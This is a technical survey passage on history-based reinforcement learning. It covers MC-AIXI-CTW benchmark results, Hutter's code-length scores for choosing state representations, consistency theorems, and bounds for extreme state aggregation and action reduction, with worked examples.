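The test problems came mostly from the literature on POMDPs. Planners that know the rules can solve most of them easily, but MC-AIXI-CTW had to learn the rules from its own experience. The 1d-maze resembles the corridor of four squares, with the third as the goal, except that moves never fail and every observation is the same. In the tiger problem, the agent chooses between two doors, one hiding gold (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (−100). It can listen first, which gives a reward of −1 and a hint that is right 85% of the time. In the extended version, it must listen while seated and stand up before opening a door.

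In the table, "memory" is the context depth divided by the number of bits per cycle. The last column shows the reward when the same learned model is used with a simpler planner that doesn't build a search tree.

| Problem | Memory (cycles) | Experience (cycles) | Simulations per action | Reward per cycle | With simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 11 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
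| Cheese maze | 9 | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 9 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 7 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 24 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 3 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 5 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

All eight scores are optimal or close to it. Choosing an action took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the agent's opponent played an equilibrium strategy, which limits any player to an average of at most 1/18 per round. Only the extended tiger problem, which requires a longer sequence of steps, needed the search tree. Veness and colleagues take this as a sign that, in such modest problems, learning an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead.

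The 4×4 grid shows how recent symbols can replace a state. The agent sees nothing and gets a reward of 1 when it enters the bottom right corner, after which it lands in a random cell. It can choose its next move using its last few actions. If it has moved right several times without a reward, it is probably at the right-hand edge and should go down.

The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 underlying states. The agent received 16 bits per cycle, indicating adjacent walls, any ghosts or food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. It lost 1 point per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught, and gained 10 per pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. Its score rose with experience and search effort, though the best possible score is unknown. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to hunt ghosts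 after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight, probably because it looked only four moves ahead and all moves there seemed about equally good.

Veness and colleagues also ran two earlier agents. U-Tree, by Andrew McCallum, grows a single context tree by splitting leaves where this helps predict reward. Active-LZ predicts using a Lempel-Ziv compression scheme. MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as both on all eight smaller problems. U-Tree did well on most of them, but its tests for splitting were so slow that 50,000 cycles could take up to two days. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it couldn't attempt tic-tac-toe because it has to go through every possible percept in each cycle. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) reports that an earlier version of MC-AIXI-CTW played biased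 rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million cycles, while Active-LZ was still short of the optimum after 100 million.

The comparison with U-Tree deserves some caution because no reference implementation was available, so the experimenters wrote and tuned their own. U-Tree also has the advantage of a small set of states, so it has fewer probabilities to estimate and doesn't need to search before each action.

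These experiments ran on eight processor cores, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. In 2026 Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI on some of the same problems: rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. It uses context trees of the same depth as MC-AIXI-CTW's, but predicts returns directly and does no look-ahead. It earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW in the same computing time, although MC-AIXI-CTW can reach the optimum with orders of magnitude more computation.

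### What a fixed depth leaves out

The counts in MC-AIXI-CTW's trees cover the agent's entire life, but they record only how often each bit followed each context. The agent identifies its current situation from only the last D bits, so every tree in the mixture puts two histories with the same last D bits into the same state. The designer chooses the family of representations by fixing the tree depth D and the order in which the trees use the bits, and the agent learns only how to weight the members of that family. In Pac-Man each cycle took 26 bits, so a depth of 96 covered less than four cycles.

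Such an agent cannot solve the T-maze, which Bram Bakker introduced in 2002. In the version in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024), the agent sees 011 or 110 at the start, depending on where the goal is. It then sees 101 all along a corridor and 010 at the junction, where it has to turn north or south. The correct turn gives a reward of 4 and the wrong one gives −1.

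Suppose the agent can only move east in the corridor, and a cycle takes seven bits (two for the action, three for the observation and two for the reward). If the junction is 14 or more steps from the start, the cue lies outside the last 96 bits, so the agent has the same context at the junction whichever cue it saw. If both cues are equally common, its trees will correctly predict that either turn succeeds half the time. The agent will average 1.5, and more experience or simulations won't help. An agent that remembered the cue would get 4.

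Deeper trees would be enough for this maze, but not for one with a long enough corridor. One version of context tree weighting has no depth limit, but in the worst case the time it takes to process each symbol grows with the length of the history.

Even without the limit, a tree can reach an old bit only by branching on the more recent ones first. This matters little in a corridor where every step looks the same. But if a light in the corridor flickers at random, so that each of 20 steps adds one random bit, there are over a million possible flicker sequences, and the tree has to learn the correct turn separately for every combination of sequence and cue. A representation that kept only the cue would need two states at the junction.

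Newer systems with a fixed window fail in the same way. *Decision Titan* (2026) tests a Decision Transformer, a neural network that chooses actions from recent experience, in a small T-maze. The network did not solve the task when its window was five steps and the cue was six steps back, but a variant with long-term memory did.

Veness and colleagues suggested widening the family by letting the nodes of a tree test any yes-or-no property of the history, such as whether the first observation was 011. The same averaging would still work. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, built an agent along these lines, with properties written in formal logic. They still described finding a good practical approximation of AIXI as an open problem. Their agent can select useful properties only from a set its designers defined.

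## What makes one state representation better than another?

Context tree weighting averages over every tree in its family. Feature reinforcement learning instead picks a single map φ and treats its states as those of an MDP, so it needs a way to rank maps. The agent can't check directly whether a map is Markov, because that requires the environment's probabilities and the agent has only its history h. In 2009 Hutter proposed a score that the agent can compute from h. This score, Cost(φ|h), is the number of bits needed to write down the rewards and the states that the map produces, and the best map is the one with the lowest cost.

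### Two-part codes

Every probability model is also a way to compress data. If a model gives a sequence the probability P, some code writes that sequence in about −log₂ P bits, so good predictions lead to short codes. For example, an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three bits.

An agent that estimates its probabilities from the data has to include them in the description, because nobody could decode the rest without them. A two-part code writes the parameters and then the data. For n independent symbols from an alphabet of size m, with observed frequencies f₁ to fₘ, its length is

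CL = n · H(f) + ½(m − 1) · log n

The entropy H(f) = −Σ fᵢ log fᵢ is the average number of bits per symbol. The other term is the number of bits needed to encode the frequencies. Only m − 1 frequencies are needed because they add up to 1.

The n observations determine each frequency only to within about 1/√n, so only about √n values are worth distinguishing. Specifying one of them takes log √n = ½ log n bits.

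In the corridor, 183 of 200 attempts to go east from square 2 succeeded. The entropy of these frequencies is 0.42 bits per attempt, so encoding the outcomes takes 84 bits. Encoding the frequency takes another 4, for a total of 88 bits, compared with 200 if each outcome were written as one bit.

Another code records the number of successes and then specifies which of the sequences with that many successes occurred, which also takes about 88 bits here. Hutter lists two more. One predicts each symbol from the counts so far, as the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator does in MC-AIXI-CTW's trees, and the other averages over all possible frequencies using Bayes' rule. The four lengths differ by at most a constant that doesn't grow with n, so the choice of code hardly matters once there is enough data.

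### From symbols to states and rewards

Successive states are not independent, so the formula doesn't apply to the state sequence as a whole. But in an MDP, the states that follow one particular state and action are independent draws from the same distribution. The agent can collect every occasion on which it went east from square 2, list the squares it reached, and code that list on its own. Hutter does this for each combination of state and action and adds up the lengths. He codes the rewards in the same way, with one list for each combination of old state, action and new state. The full score is

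Cost(φ|h) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(φ)

The last term is the length of a description of the map, such as the number of bits needed to write down a context tree. It breaks ties between maps that agree on every history so far but differ on longer ones. Hutter allows dropping it if the candidates are few and simple, and an earlier version in *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) didn't have it. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) say in *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning* that it is normally a small constant that practical programs can ignore.

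A map with a single state has a state code of zero bits, but it lumps all the rewards together, which hides any pattern in them. A map with many states may predict the rewards perfectly, but its state code is long because it has to record many transition frequencies (39,600 for 100 states and four actions).

Most of these transitions may never happen. In the corridor, each combination of square and action leads to only two of the four squares. Hutter therefore also gives a sparse code, which records with one bit whether each possible successor ever occurred and uses ½ log n bits only for those that did.

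At the extreme φ(h) = h, no state recurs, so each state's list has only one entry. Both terms of the formula are zero for such a list, so the formula wrongly gives the states and rewards a code length of zero. Their actual code length consists entirely of the constants that the formula omits. The score is therefore meaningful only for maps whose states recur several times.

Between these extremes, Hutter expects the cost to be lowest for a map that keeps all the information relevant to the rewards and nothing else. In practice, the states of the lowest-cost map will usually be only approximately Markov. He says small maps are preferable mainly because they generalise better, rather than because they save computation.

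### Remembering coin flips

Hutter illustrates the score with a process that can be worked out by hand. In each cycle the agent observes the flip of a fair coin, 0 or 1. The reward is 2 × (previous flip) + (current flip), so it is 0, 1, 2 or 3. There is only one action, so the only question is what to remember. Each candidate map keeps the last k flips, for a different k. To keep the example small, Hutter codes each reward given only the state just reached, and sets CL(φ) to zero.

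With k = 0 there is one state. Each reward occurs a quarter of the time, so encoding it takes two bits. This map does not capture that a reward of 3 can never follow a reward of 0.

With k = 1 the state is the current flip. State 0 allows rewards of 0 and 2, and state 1 allows 1 and 3. The agent again needs two bits per cycle, one for the state and one for the reward, but it has more frequencies to record. This map therefore always needs a longer code than the map that remembers nothing.

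With k = 2, each state has two equally common successors, so encoding the next state takes one bit per cycle, and that state determines the reward. The data take half as many bits as before, but there are now 24 frequencies to record, 12 for transitions and 12 for rewards. With k = 3 there are 80, and the additional ones don't improve any prediction.

| Flips kept | State code | Reward code | Cost at n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 1,000 |
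|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2n + 1.5 log n | 38 | 71.5 | 2,015 |
| 1 | n + log(n/2) | n + 3 log(n/2) | 44 | 80 | 2,036 |
| 2 | n + 6 log(n/4) | 6 log(n/4) | 40 | 68 | 1,096 |
| 3 | n + 28 log(n/8) | 12 log(n/8) | 56 | 112 | 1,279 |

After 16 flips, the agent has seen each pair of flips only about four times, and the best map is the one that forgets everything. From the 25th flip on, the map with two flips is best. These figures assume that every pair occurs exactly as often as expected. The omitted constants could also shift the crossover noticeably, since only two bits separate the maps at n = 16. The difference in the number of bits needed to encode the data grows by one per cycle, whereas the number needed to encode the parameters grows only with the logarithm of n. The agent thus starts with a coarse representation and moves to a finer one when it has enough experience.

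The map with three flips predicts no better than the map with two, so its code never becomes as short. It is 183 bits longer after 1,000 flips and 276 bits longer after 10,000. The sparse code would reduce the difference at 1,000 flips to 76 bits, since most of the transitions between the map's eight states are impossible.

Which map has the shortest code also depends on how the rewards are coded. If each reward may depend on the old state as well as the new one, as in the general formula, each state needs to record only one flip, because the old and new states together contain both. The code length at n = 1,000 then falls to about 1,057 bits. In this example, a map that keeps only half the needed information does not shorten the code, but Hutter expects that in more realistic problems some approximate map will usually have the shortest code.

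### Why this is not ordinary minimum description length

The minimum description length principle says to choose the model that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the description of the model itself. Hutter points out that his score isn't an application of this principle, though it looks like one. The principle normally compares models of the same data, but each map produces its own sequence of states, so the agent is comparing descriptions of different sequences. The agent never encodes its observations, and in general it couldn't recover them from the states.

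The penalty CL(φ) is redundant in a strict coding sense, because one can decode the states and rewards without knowing which map produced them. Hutter suggests treating the whole score as a code for the rewards, with the states as an intermediate construction. The actions need no code because the agent chooses them.

Leaving the observations out of the score helps when they contain details the agent doesn't need. Suppose a self-driving car's camera shows clouds, whose movement is partly predictable. Ordinary minimum description length could favor adding states that track the clouds, because those states could shorten the description of the images. Under Hutter's score, a map that ignores the clouds doesn't have to predict them.

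In practice this advantage often disappears. Daswani and colleagues note that with context trees of at least one level, which most programs use, the observations can be recovered from the sequence of states. Coding the states therefore amounts to coding the observations. This is true of the coin-flip maps with k of 1 or more, since every state includes the latest flip. In a 2014 review of the field, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter warn that features with no bearing on value can distort the score, which results in maps much larger than necessary.

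With maps that discard observations, the risk is the opposite, that the chosen map may be too small. A map can score well because its states are easy to predict, even if they contain little information about the rewards.

### Summing the states out

Hutter thought that coding the states probably penalised large maps too heavily, since the states matter only for predicting rewards. His improved score, ICost, removes the states from the description.

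The agent first applies φ to its history as before and estimates U(s′, r′ | s, a), the frequency with which action a in state s led to state s′ and reward r′. It then ignores which states occurred and asks how probable the actual rewards were, given the actions, under a model with these frequencies and hidden states. To find out, it adds up the probabilities of all possible state sequences:

P(rewards | actions) = Σ Π U(sₜ, rₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

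The sum runs over the state sequences and the product over the cycles. With m states there are mⁿ sequences, but the agent doesn't have to list them. It can go through the history once and keep a single number for each state, much as in the belief update for a POMDP, which takes about m² operations per cycle. The improved score is

ICost(φ|h) = −log P(rewards | actions) + ½M · log n + CL(φ)

where M is the number of independent parameters in U. The observations affect the result only through the estimated frequencies.

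Suppose Hutter's example had a second fair coin that didn't affect the reward. A map that records the second coin's latest flip along with the last two flips of the original coin needs one extra bit per cycle to encode its states, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 cycles. ICost instead sums over both values of the irrelevant coin, so the data part stays the same and only the extra parameters increase the map's ICost.

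Hutter considered going further by coding the rewards only approximately, or coding only their expected sums, which an agent uses to choose its actions. He rejected the idea because the algorithms he used for learning and exploring an MDP need the individual rewards. He also left open whether minimising ICost is the right criterion.

### When the cheapest map is a bad one

Yang-Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which they think the original score gives the wrong answer. The environment has two possible observations. In each cycle the observation stays the same with probability 0.9 and changes with probability 0.1. After a change, the reward is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. If the observation stays the same, the reward is always 0. One map records whether the observation has just changed, and the other has a single state.

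In the long run, the map that records changes takes 0.517 bits per cycle, of which 0.47 are for its states. The map with a single state takes only 0.08, so it gets the better score even though it is worse at predicting rewards. Yang-Zhao and colleagues add that sparse rewards make the problem worse, because failing to predict a rare reward adds very few bits compared with describing the states.

The example is less damaging than it seems. Changes in the observation are independent of one another, so knowing that one has just occurred doesn't help predict the next reward, which is 1 with probability 0.01 after every history. The larger map "predicts" only a reward that arrives at the same time as the change. The single state is Markov, and since actions have no effect, no agent could get more reward by using the larger map.

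The objection becomes serious if the observation comes before the decision. Suppose in each cycle the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then bets on heads or tails. It earns 1 if it names the side it saw and 0 otherwise. An agent that remembers the result until it bets can win every time, while an agent with a single state wins half the time. The table shows the scores after 1,000 random bets.

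| Score | Single state | State = coin just seen |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | 1,009 | 1,044 |
| Improved cost, data part | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reward code alone | 1,009 | 28 |

The original cost is lower for the useless map. Recording the coin saves one bit per cycle in the reward code but adds one to the state code, so the difference depends only on the number of parameters, and the single-state map has fewer. The improved cost doesn't help, because it measures how well the agent could predict its rewards from its actions alone, and nobody can predict the outcome of a random bet without seeing the coin.

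*Consistency of Feature Markov Processes* (Hutter and Sunehag, 2010) had described both weaknesses in general terms. It says that the original cost may lead to a smaller state space than desired if maps can discard observations, and that the improved cost may ignore information that is useful for only a limited number of steps ahead.

One remedy is to change the weights. Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, multiply the state code by α, the reward code by 1 − α, and the penalty for parameters by β. A small α gives rewards more weight, and a small β allows a detailed map to be selected with less data. Scaling the parameter penalty is common in statistics. The Akaike information criterion, a standard way to compare models, corresponds to β = 2/ln n, which is about 0.29 for 1,000 data points.

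Nguyen and colleagues introduced α partly to speed up the search for a good map, and the coin flips show how it could. Under the original cost, a search that adds one flip of memory at a time has to go from 2,015 bits up to 2,036 before it can reach 1,096. With α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the cost falls at each of these steps, from 1,813 with no flips to 1,025 with one and 148 with two. It rises to 195 with three.

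They also state that the weights stop mattering once there is enough data. This is true of β, because the number of bits needed to encode the parameters grows only logarithmically, but not of α in general. Suppose that in the betting game the coin the agent sees matches the winning side only 85% of the time. If the agent remembers the coin, each cycle takes 1 bit for the state and 0.61 for the reward. If it uses a single state, each cycle takes 1 bit for the reward and none for the state. With equal weights, the single state scores better by a margin that keeps growing. Remembering the coin scores better only if α is below about 0.28, and the agent has no obvious way to find that out from the score itself.

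Yang-Zhao and colleagues go further and drop the state code altogether, leaving

CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(φ)

They argue that the state code ignores reward and is best understood as a way to keep the MDP easy to learn. In the betting game, their version correctly selects the representation that scores 28 bits over the one that scores 1,009.

But the state code also prevents a map from scoring well just by returning the latest reward as its state. Such a map is possible because the state is a function of the history, which includes the latest reward. It would reduce the reward code to almost zero length, but this wouldn't lower the original cost, because the state code would then have to describe the rewards instead. Under the reward-only score, the map would look nearly perfect, so the designer has to exclude it from the candidates.

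Delayed rewards cause another problem. Suppose the agent receives its winnings one cycle after the bet. A map could have the states "won" and "lost" for the cycle in between, but only one state for the moment of betting. This map would predict every payment exactly, but an agent using it would still have to guess how to bet.

Daswani and colleagues replace the codes with a criterion based on Q-values. For each map they look for the Q-values that minimise

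½ Σ [ rₜ₊₁ + γ · max Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]² + ½β · |S| · |A| · log n

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The bracket is the amount by which a Q-value differs from the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. The last term is a penalty for the number of Q-values, and its β plays much the same role as before. The formula can still be read as a code length if one codes each reward with a bell curve centred on Q(sₜ, aₜ) minus the discounted value of the next state.

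In the betting game with a reliable coin, a map that remembers the coin has a squared error of zero, while a map with a single state has an error of 125 after 1,000 bets. Their penalties are about 20β and 10β respectively, so the map that remembers the coin has the lower total of error and penalty when β is below 12.5. The criterion also works when winnings are delayed, because a state in which the agent can't tell a good bet from a bad one has a large error even if the reward comes later.

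However, this agent doesn't learn how its states follow one another. The 2014 review notes that an agent with a model of the transitions can use planning methods and may need less data. In the same year, Hutter wrote that requiring the states to be even approximately an MDP is overly restrictive, since some non-Markov summaries are also good enough for choosing actions.

### What the consistency theorem proves

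Even a well-chosen score is of little use if the agent keeps picking bad maps no matter how much data it has. Hutter and Sunehag showed that, under certain conditions, this does not happen. Their main theorem covers a passive observer predicting a sequence of symbols, with no actions or rewards.

The theorem covers a finite list of maps, each a finite-state machine that computes its new state from the previous state and the latest symbol. The maps must have bounded memory, meaning that some fixed number of recent symbols always determines the state. The sequence must come from a machine of the same kind, in which every state can be reached from every other. The penalty for complexity may grow with the amount of data, but more slowly than in proportion to it. A penalty of half a log n per parameter meets this condition.

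By the theorem, with probability 1, there is a time after which the map with the lowest cost is always one of those that give the best possible model of the sequence. If the list contains a map that can reproduce the true probabilities, the agent's estimates will converge to them.

The proof compares how fast the terms grow. For each map, the number of bits per symbol settles to a fixed value. A map whose value is above the minimum uses a fixed number of extra bits per symbol, so its total excess grows in proportion to n. The penalty grows more slowly, so it cannot offset this excess forever. Because the list is finite, there is a single time after which all the inferior maps score worse than those at the minimum. In the coin-flip example, forgetting everything adds one bit per flip, and N is about 25 if the frequencies are typical.

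The theorem gives no bound on N and doesn't guarantee the smallest map. For example, a map that keeps two flips and one that keeps three both reproduce the coin-flip process exactly, so both count as best, although the penalty favours the smaller one.

For an infinite list of maps, Hutter and Sunehag need stronger assumptions. There must be only finitely many maps of any given size, which is true of context trees. The penalty must also be large enough that, after some point, no larger model scores better than the smallest correct one. The agent then eventually settles on maps with no more states than that model. Earlier work had shown that a penalty of log n times a cubic polynomial in the number of states is sufficient for a related class of models. Hutter and Sunehag only conjectured that the usual penalty of ½ log n per parameter is enough in the simpler case where the symbols determine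 the states.

The assumption of bounded memory excludes some useful maps. In the T-maze, a machine could store the cue in its state until the agent reaches the junction. If the corridor can be any length, no fixed number of recent symbols determines that state, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Hutter and Sunehag extend the result to an observer who predicts one sequence with the help of another, such as rewards from observations. With the improved cost, the chosen map eventually gives the best model of the rewards, but only in the sense of the betting game, where the single state also counts as best. Applying the original cost to both sequences together gives a stronger result, because the agent then finds the true model of everything it observes if its list allows this. However, it may need many more states than the rewards require.

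A short final part of the paper deals with an agent that acts. The theorem still holds for the improved cost if the environment is a bounded-memory machine in which the agent can't get permanently stuck, and if the frequency of each action in each of the machine's states converges. An agent that is still changing its policy may not meet the last condition. An agent could meet it by giving up an action completely, but would then learn nothing more about what that action does. The theorem also doesn't cover how to choose actions, which Hutter and Sunehag left to later work.

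Daswani and colleagues note that the same argument works for their criterion, and for any score that adds up terms depending on the state, action, next state and reward. They concede that their own agent doesn't meet the argument's conditions, because its policy changes whenever it adopts a new map. They think an analysis of how the score behaves with limited data would be more meaningful than this long-run guarantee, but they did not carry out that analysis.

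## How much of the history can be thrown away without losing good decisions?

The scores in the previous section rank maps by how well their states predict rewards or later states. The final goal, however, is for an agent that remembers only the state to still choose well. Hutter proved in 2014 that this is often possible even if the states are far from Markov.

### Merging histories with the same future

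Suppose first that φ is Markov, so that all histories in a state s give the same probabilities for the next state and reward. These probabilities define a small MDP, which the agent can solve by value iteration. Let q(s, a) be the optimal Q-values of the small MDP and Q(h, a) those of the original process. Hutter shows that q(s, a) = Q(h, a) for every history h in s, so the best policy for the small MDP is also best for the original process.

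For the proof, let δ be the least upper bound on the gap between q(s, a) and Q(h, a) over all histories and actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1−γ) and δ is finite. The Bellman equations for q and Q contain the same expected reward and the same probabilities of reaching each next state. They can differ only in the value of what follows, by at most δ, and both equations multiply that value by γ. So no gap exceeds γδ, which means δ ≤ γδ. Since γ is less than 1, δ must be 0. An operation that shrinks every gap by a fixed factor is called a contraction, and the same property makes value iteration converge.

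This kind of condition is called bisimulation when it is used to merge the states of a large MDP. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives them the same expected reward and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. Hutter's Markov condition is slightly stricter, because it requires the whole distribution of rewards to match.

Exact matches are rare in practice. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a bound for approximate ones. Suppose that within each of m groups, the expected rewards and the probabilities of moving to each group differ by at most η. A policy that is optimal for the merged MDP then loses at most

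2η · (1 + γ(m − 1)) / (1−γ)²

With ten groups, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.001, this is 1.82, when the highest possible value is 10.

### States that need not be Markov

Bisimulation preserves distinctions that may not affect any decision. It separates two situations of equal value if one gives reward now and the other gives reward later. Hutter gives an example with four observations and no choice of action, which the table shows for γ = 0.9.

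| Observation | Next observation | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 or 10, equally likely | 0.237 | 4.737 |
| 10 | 01 | 0 | 4.737 |
| 01 | 00 or 11, equally likely | 0.763 | 5.263 |
| 11 | 00 | 1 | 5.263 |

Let φ keep only the last digit, so that 00 and 10 become state 0, and 01 and 11 become state 1. This map is not even approximately Markov, because the next state is 0 half the time after 00 but never after 10. Yet the two observations in each state have the same value.

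The agent can still treat its two states as an MDP. Hutter defines this surrogate MDP by averaging over the histories that share a state:

p(s′, r′ | s, a) = Σ B(h | s, a) · P_φ(s′, r′ | h, a)

The sum runs over all histories h in s, of any length, and B gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1 for each state and action. In the example, 00 accounts for two thirds of the visits to state 0 in the long run. With these weights, the surrogate MDP stays in state 0 with probability 1/3, moves to state 1 with probability 2/3, and gives an average reward of 0.158. The value of state 0 is then 0.158 + 0.9 × (4.737/3 + 2 × 5.263/3), which is again 4.737.

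Any other weights would give the same value. The Bellman equation holds for each history in the group, and its left side is the same for all of them. The values on the right side depend only on the next state. Any weighted average of these equations therefore also holds, and that average is the Bellman equation of the surrogate MDP. The surrogate MDP therefore has the correct Q-values, even though its transition probabilities are wrong.

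The agent doesn't have to pick the weights. If it counts transitions as though its states were Markov, the frequencies converge under mild conditions to the transition probabilities of a surrogate MDP that weights histories by how often they arise. One sufficient condition is that the process is stationary and ergodic, meaning its statistics don't change over time and can be estimated from a single long run. Hutter thinks this may explain why algorithms designed for MDPs sometimes work well on problems that aren't MDPs.

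### How much a rough match costs

Now suppose that the histories in each state have Q-values within ε of one another for every action. Averaging the Bellman equations then introduces an error of up to ε, so the argument about the largest gap gives δ ≤ γδ + ε, and therefore δ ≤ ε/(1−γ).

An agent that uses the surrogate MDP may overrate the action it picks by δ and underrate the best action by δ. A single choice can therefore cost up to 2ε/(1−γ). The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most

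2ε / (1−γ)²

With γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is 200ε. To keep it below 1, a tenth of the highest possible value, the Q-values within a state must agree to within 0.005.

This result limits how many states any problem can require. Hutter constructs a map that rounds the Q-value of each action down to a multiple of ε and uses the list of rounded values as the state. Each Q-value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so it has at most 1/(ε(1−γ)) + 1 possible rounded values. To keep the loss below a target ε′, set ε = ε′(1−γ)²/2. The number of rounded values is then at most 2/(ε′(1−γ)³) + 1, which Hutter simplifies to 3/(ε′(1−γ)³). The state contains one such value for each action, so the number of states is at most

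( 3 / (ε′(1−γ)³) )^|A|

where |A| is the number of actions. He calls this extreme state aggregation. With γ = 0.9 and ε′ = 1, each action has up to 3,000 rounded values. Two actions need at most nine million states, and ten actions need at most 6 × 10^34.

The bound is the same for every environment, no matter how complicated its observations are or how far back it depends on the past. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* points out that a map with Markov states has no such guarantee, because a fixed number of states may no longer be Markov in a more complicated environment. With ten actions, however, the bound is useless for estimating how much memory an agent needs.

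### Keeping only the best action and its value

The exponent comes from recording a Q-value for every action. To act well, an agent seems to need less, perhaps only the best action and its value. If the same rounding were fine enough, a problem with ten actions would then need about 20,000 states.

Knowing only the value of a history is not enough to make good decisions. In the betting game from the previous section, seeing heads and seeing tails have the same value but require different bets.

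The best action alone is not enough either. Hutter shows this with an example that has two observations, 0 and 1, and two actions, α and β. In the simplest version, γ is 0, so only the next reward counts.

| Action | Reward after seeing 0 | Reward after seeing 1 | Next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | always 0 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

Action α is better after either observation, but an agent that merges the two observations into one state concludes from its average rewards that β is better there. If it always chooses α, it always sees 0 and earns 1/6 per step. If it always chooses β, it sees each observation half the time and earns 1/4 per step.

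This result depends on how the agent gathers its data. If it had tossed a fair coin to choose each action, α would have averaged 0.375 and β 0.125, and the agent would have picked α. β does earn more in the long run, and for a more patient agent, with γ above 0.4, it is the best action after seeing 0. Hutter notes, however, that similar examples exist for every discount factor.

Hutter proved that when histories merged into one state share a best action and have exactly the same value, the surrogate MDP's best policy is also optimal in the original environment. He could not show that the loss stays small when the values agree only to within ε, and he published the question as an open problem.

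Hutter later answered the question himself in the journal version, *Extreme state aggregation beyond Markov decision processes* (2016). According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, the answer is no. For any discount factor γ, the loss can be arbitrarily large. This requires large rewards, since the loss cannot exceed 1/(1−γ) when rewards are between 0 and 1.

A made-up case with γ = 0 shows how this can happen. Suppose a state merges two kinds of history, X and Y. Action a gives a reward of 1 after X and 0.99 after Y. Action b gives 0.999 after X and −99 after Y. Action a is best after both, and its rewards after X and Y differ by only 0.01. Suppose the agent has tried a equally often after X and Y, but only one in 100,000 of its attempts at b came after Y. Its average reward is 0.995 for a and 0.998 for b, so it switches to b and gets −99 instead of 0.99 every time Y comes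 up.

Majeed hoped that such losses would at least be small on average, because the disastrous histories in such cases are rare. Majeed's thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, reports tests of this idea on batches of 1,000 random MDPs, each with 64 states and two actions. The size of the loss had no linear relationship to how rare a state was, and the average loss did not stay small. Majeed concluded that this kind of merging probably can't be made to work. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for Hutter's counterexample, because a bound on the average loss doesn't require a linear relationship, and because the thesis also reports losses when the merged states had exactly equal values, which Hutter's theorem seems to rule out.

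A stricter rule, which merges histories only if they have similar values and share all their nearly optimal actions rather than just one best action, did better. It would keep X and Y apart, because b is nearly optimal after X and terrible after Y. Majeed found no random MDP in which the rule failed, and conjectured that the loss is always small. The number of states would still grow exponentially, in proportion to 2^|A|, because each state must record which actions are nearly optimal, but for ten actions this factor is only 1,024. The conjecture had neither a proof nor a counterexample when the thesis appeared in 2021.

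### Merging actions as well

A map φ merges histories but leaves the set of actions unchanged. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) studies homomorphisms, which map a history and an action together to a state and an abstract action.

In one example, an agent has to reach the top right corner of a grid. The grid is almost symmetric about the diagonal through that corner, so going up on one side of the diagonal corresponds to going right on the other. A homomorphism can merge each cell with its mirror image and relabel the moves, which removes about half the cells. Merging the cells without relabelling the moves would confuse good moves with bad ones.

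Majeed and Hutter then break the symmetry without changing any Q-value. They choose a cell whose upper neighbour is worth 3.74 and whose lower neighbour is worth 3.01, and reverse its controls so that "up" moves the agent down and "down" moves it up. To compensate, they add 0.73γ to the reward for "up" and subtract the same amount from the reward for "down". A Markov homomorphism can no longer merge the cell with its mirror image, because the two now behave differently, but a homomorphism based on Q-values still can.

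If all merged pairs of history and action have Q-values within ε of one another, the agent provably loses at most 4ε/(1−γ)², twice Hutter's bound for merging histories alone. The state must depend only on the history, because otherwise it could depend on the action the agent was about to choose.

### Choosing an action in binary steps

Merging actions doesn't help if they all have different effects. In *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed and Hutter (2020) instead split each choice into a series of yes-or-no decisions. With 16 actions, the agent first picks one half of the list, then half of what remains, and reaches a single action after four decisions. If there are only ten actions, repeating some of them under new names extends the list to 16.

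Between binary decisions, the environment does not change, and the agent receives a reward of 0 and sees its last observation again. To keep these extra steps from making the agent more short-sighted, the discount factor for each binary decision is λ = γ^(1/d), where d is the number of decisions per action. For γ = 0.9 and d = 4, λ is about 0.974. With this discount factor, a policy that is optimal for the binary version is also optimal for the original problem.

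Each decision has only two options, so a state needs only two Q-values. The Q-value of choosing one half of the list is the value of the best action in that half, with some additional discounting for the decisions still to come. The exponent in Hutter's bound therefore falls from |A| to 2. The longer planning horizon costs something in return, and the new bound is

4 · ⌈1 − γ + log₂|A|⌉⁶ / (γ²ε²(1−γ)⁶)

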